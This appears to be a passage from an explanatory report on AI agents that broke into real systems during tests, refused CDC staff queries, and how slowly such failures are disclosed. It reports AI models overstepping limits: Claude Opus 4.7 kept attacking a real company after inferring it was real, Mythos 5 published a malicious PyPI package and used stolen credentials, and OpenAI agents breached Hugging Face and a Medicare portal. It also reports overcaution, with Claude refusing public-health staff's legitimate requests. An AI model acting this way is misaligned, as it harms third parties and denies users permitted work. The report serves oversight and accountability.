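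OpenAI sent its notice on September 10 to a mailbox where members of the public report security flaws. Staff opened it almost 36 hours later in a daily check. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 24, Australian time. He had good reason to blame OpenAI for the delay, but he also wanted investigators to find out why government systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

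Much of this timeline became public because a senator, Fatima Payman, asked for the correspondence. The government tabled almost 100 pages of it in parliament in November. It published 18 recommendations from its own review of the incident but not the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a blog post relaying the Guardian's reporting.

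The blog also quotes a recommendation that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". This is weaker than the obligation described in Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), although the government says it accepts the recommendations in full. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* points out that companies currently decide whether to disclose such incidents.

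OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now watches its agents in real time during tests. He said this had let it notify New South Wales of another intrusion within 48 hours. If so, OpenAI could probably have avoided most of the 84-day delay.

### Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported the results on July 30, and the company later disclosed a fourth incident.

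The cause was the misconfigured internet connection described earlier, but the three models responded to it differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. It broke into the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. At one point it kept attacking after working out that the system was probably real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company whose malware scanner automatically installs new packages, and Claude used credentials stolen from it to get further into that company's systems.
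- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the system was real.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) gives the fullest account of the first two. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an "operational failure" than to misalignment because evaluators had told Claude it had no internet access. That is a fair description of the third case, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which had the evidence it needed to stop.

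Anthropic later ran two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, through a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario. Both did harm substantially less often, though still at "concerning rates", and only after stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic adds that the safeguards on its commercial products would have provided a layer of defense that the tests lacked. Claude Gov has weaker safeguards, so it wouldn't have the same protection.

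According to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026), Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on July 23, found the three breaches the next day and contacted the victims on July 27. The earliest breach dated from April. The two organizations Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed anything.

### Refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

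The best-documented failure in a government deployment was much milder. In 2025, commercial Claude refused requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Public-health staff have good reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens, and a safeguard built for the general public might well block such questions, but the court record doesn't specify which prompts Claude refused.

Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that it "worked promptly" with its partners and the government once it learned of the problem. The court found nothing to suggest that the agency suspected malice or negligence, or that it disliked the solution. But the repair may not have been quick. The court quotes a message, apparently from Anthropic's emails with the Pentagon, that describes the issue as "now almost resolved". Those emails began on December 4, 2025, so some of the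 problem probably remained until at least then.

A refusal is a failure that users see immediately. The public learned of this refusal through the lawsuit, in which the government repeatedly cited it as evidence against Anthropic.

### Mistaken strikes and spills

A targeting error would be far more serious and harder to trace. In their insider-risk memorandum, Pistillo and colleagues cite press reports that AI helps identify and rank targets in live operations. They use the reports as evidence of what AI can access and don't link them to a mistaken strike, so the memorandum doesn't establish whether AI has contributed to one.

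Even a careful inquiry might not establish whether a model contributed to a mistaken strike. Suppose a bomb hits a clinic that moved into an old barracks two years ago. The database may have been out of date, the model may have ranked an old entry too highly, or the officer may have approved the target without checking recent images. An inquiry that blamed outdated intelligence could be right in all three cases without showing what the model did. A saved copy of the model's input and output would be strong evidence of its role, while proof that the unit used Maven that week would be weak evidence because Maven does so many different jobs.

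A spill is an accidental release of information, whereas a leak is deliberate. An officer could cause a spill by pasting a secret paragraph into GenAI.mil, which is cleared only for unclassified work, even if the model made no mistakes. An AI agent could cause one by copying a file from a restricted folder to a shared one. The memorandum warns that models' mistakes could cause spills but gives no example from GenAI.mil.

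IBTimes UK has reported an allegation that an Accenture contractor linked a personal Claude agent to a Pentagon system. If the allegation is true, the failure was presumably a person bringing in an unapproved tool rather than an approved agent going wrong.

### How long disclosure took

The counts below start on the first day of each breach and use the calendar dates above. Anthropic hasn't specified the day of its earliest breach, so its row gives a range covering all of April.

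| Case | Setting | Who noticed | When the affected party knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take over OpenAI's package server, from June 26 | OpenAI's testing | OpenAI | July 5 (9 days) | By August 26 (at most 61 days) |
| Hugging Face, from July 11 | OpenAI's testing | Hugging Face | Breach: by July 16 (at most 5 days). OpenAI's role: July 20 (9 days) | Breach: July 16 (5 days). OpenAI's role: July 21 (10 days) |
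| Medicare portal, June 18 | OpenAI's internal evaluation | OpenAI, after 54 days | September 10 (84 days) | September 24 (98 days) |
| Anthropic's earliest breach, April | Anthropic's testing, run by a partner | Anthropic | July 27 at the earliest (88 to 117 days) | July 30 (91 to 120 days) |
| Refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 2025 | Civilian government use of a commercial product | Presumably the agency's staff | Immediately | During the 2026 lawsuit |

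Hugging Face found the breach quickly and helped start the searches that uncovered others. OpenAI might have discovered its own part anyway, since the July 19 alert came from its own monitoring. But the Medicare breach turned up in a review that followed the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's disclosure. If Hugging Face had not noticed the attack, the Medicare breach and what Anthropic found might have gone undetected for much longer.

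### Why silence from classified networks means little

These cases became public through a victim, company disclosures, a parliamentary request and a lawsuit. Most of these channels, and leaks to the press, are weaker for systems on a classified network.

An agent on an air-gapped network can't easily break into an outside company, so there may be no outside victim with logs of its own. People near a mistaken strike can report the explosion, but they can't see whether a model proposed the target. A soldier who gives a reporter classified logs risks prison.

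Company disclosure depends on access to usage records. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian committee that the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. Anthropic can't run such a search for Claude Gov because it can't see how the Pentagon uses the model. It also told the California court that, outside the dispute over usage limits, it had "only ever received positive feedback about Claude's performance" from government customers. A supplier without access to usage records would receive the same feedback if users had missed the model's mistakes or kept them secret.

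Lawsuits reveal the failures that help one side's case. The government had a reason to publicize Claude's refusals but would have none to publicize an error in its own targeting. The public record may therefore overrepresent refusals, which annoy users immediately, relative to bad summaries that nobody questioned.

Actual failures may be rarer on classified networks. OpenAI's test environment had a package server with a route to the internet, and a true air gap would probably have kept the company's agents away from Hugging Face.

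When failures on a classified network rarely become public, the absence of reports is only weak evidence that the network is safe. As a rough calculation, suppose a network had 20 serious failures and each independently had a 2% chance of becoming public. The chance that none became public would be 0.98^20, or about 67%. On a network with no failures, the chance of no reports would be 100%, which is only 1.5 times as high. The absence of reports isn't evidence of hidden disasters either. If each failure had a 50% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of the 20 would be roughly one in a million, so the absence of reports would be very reassuring.
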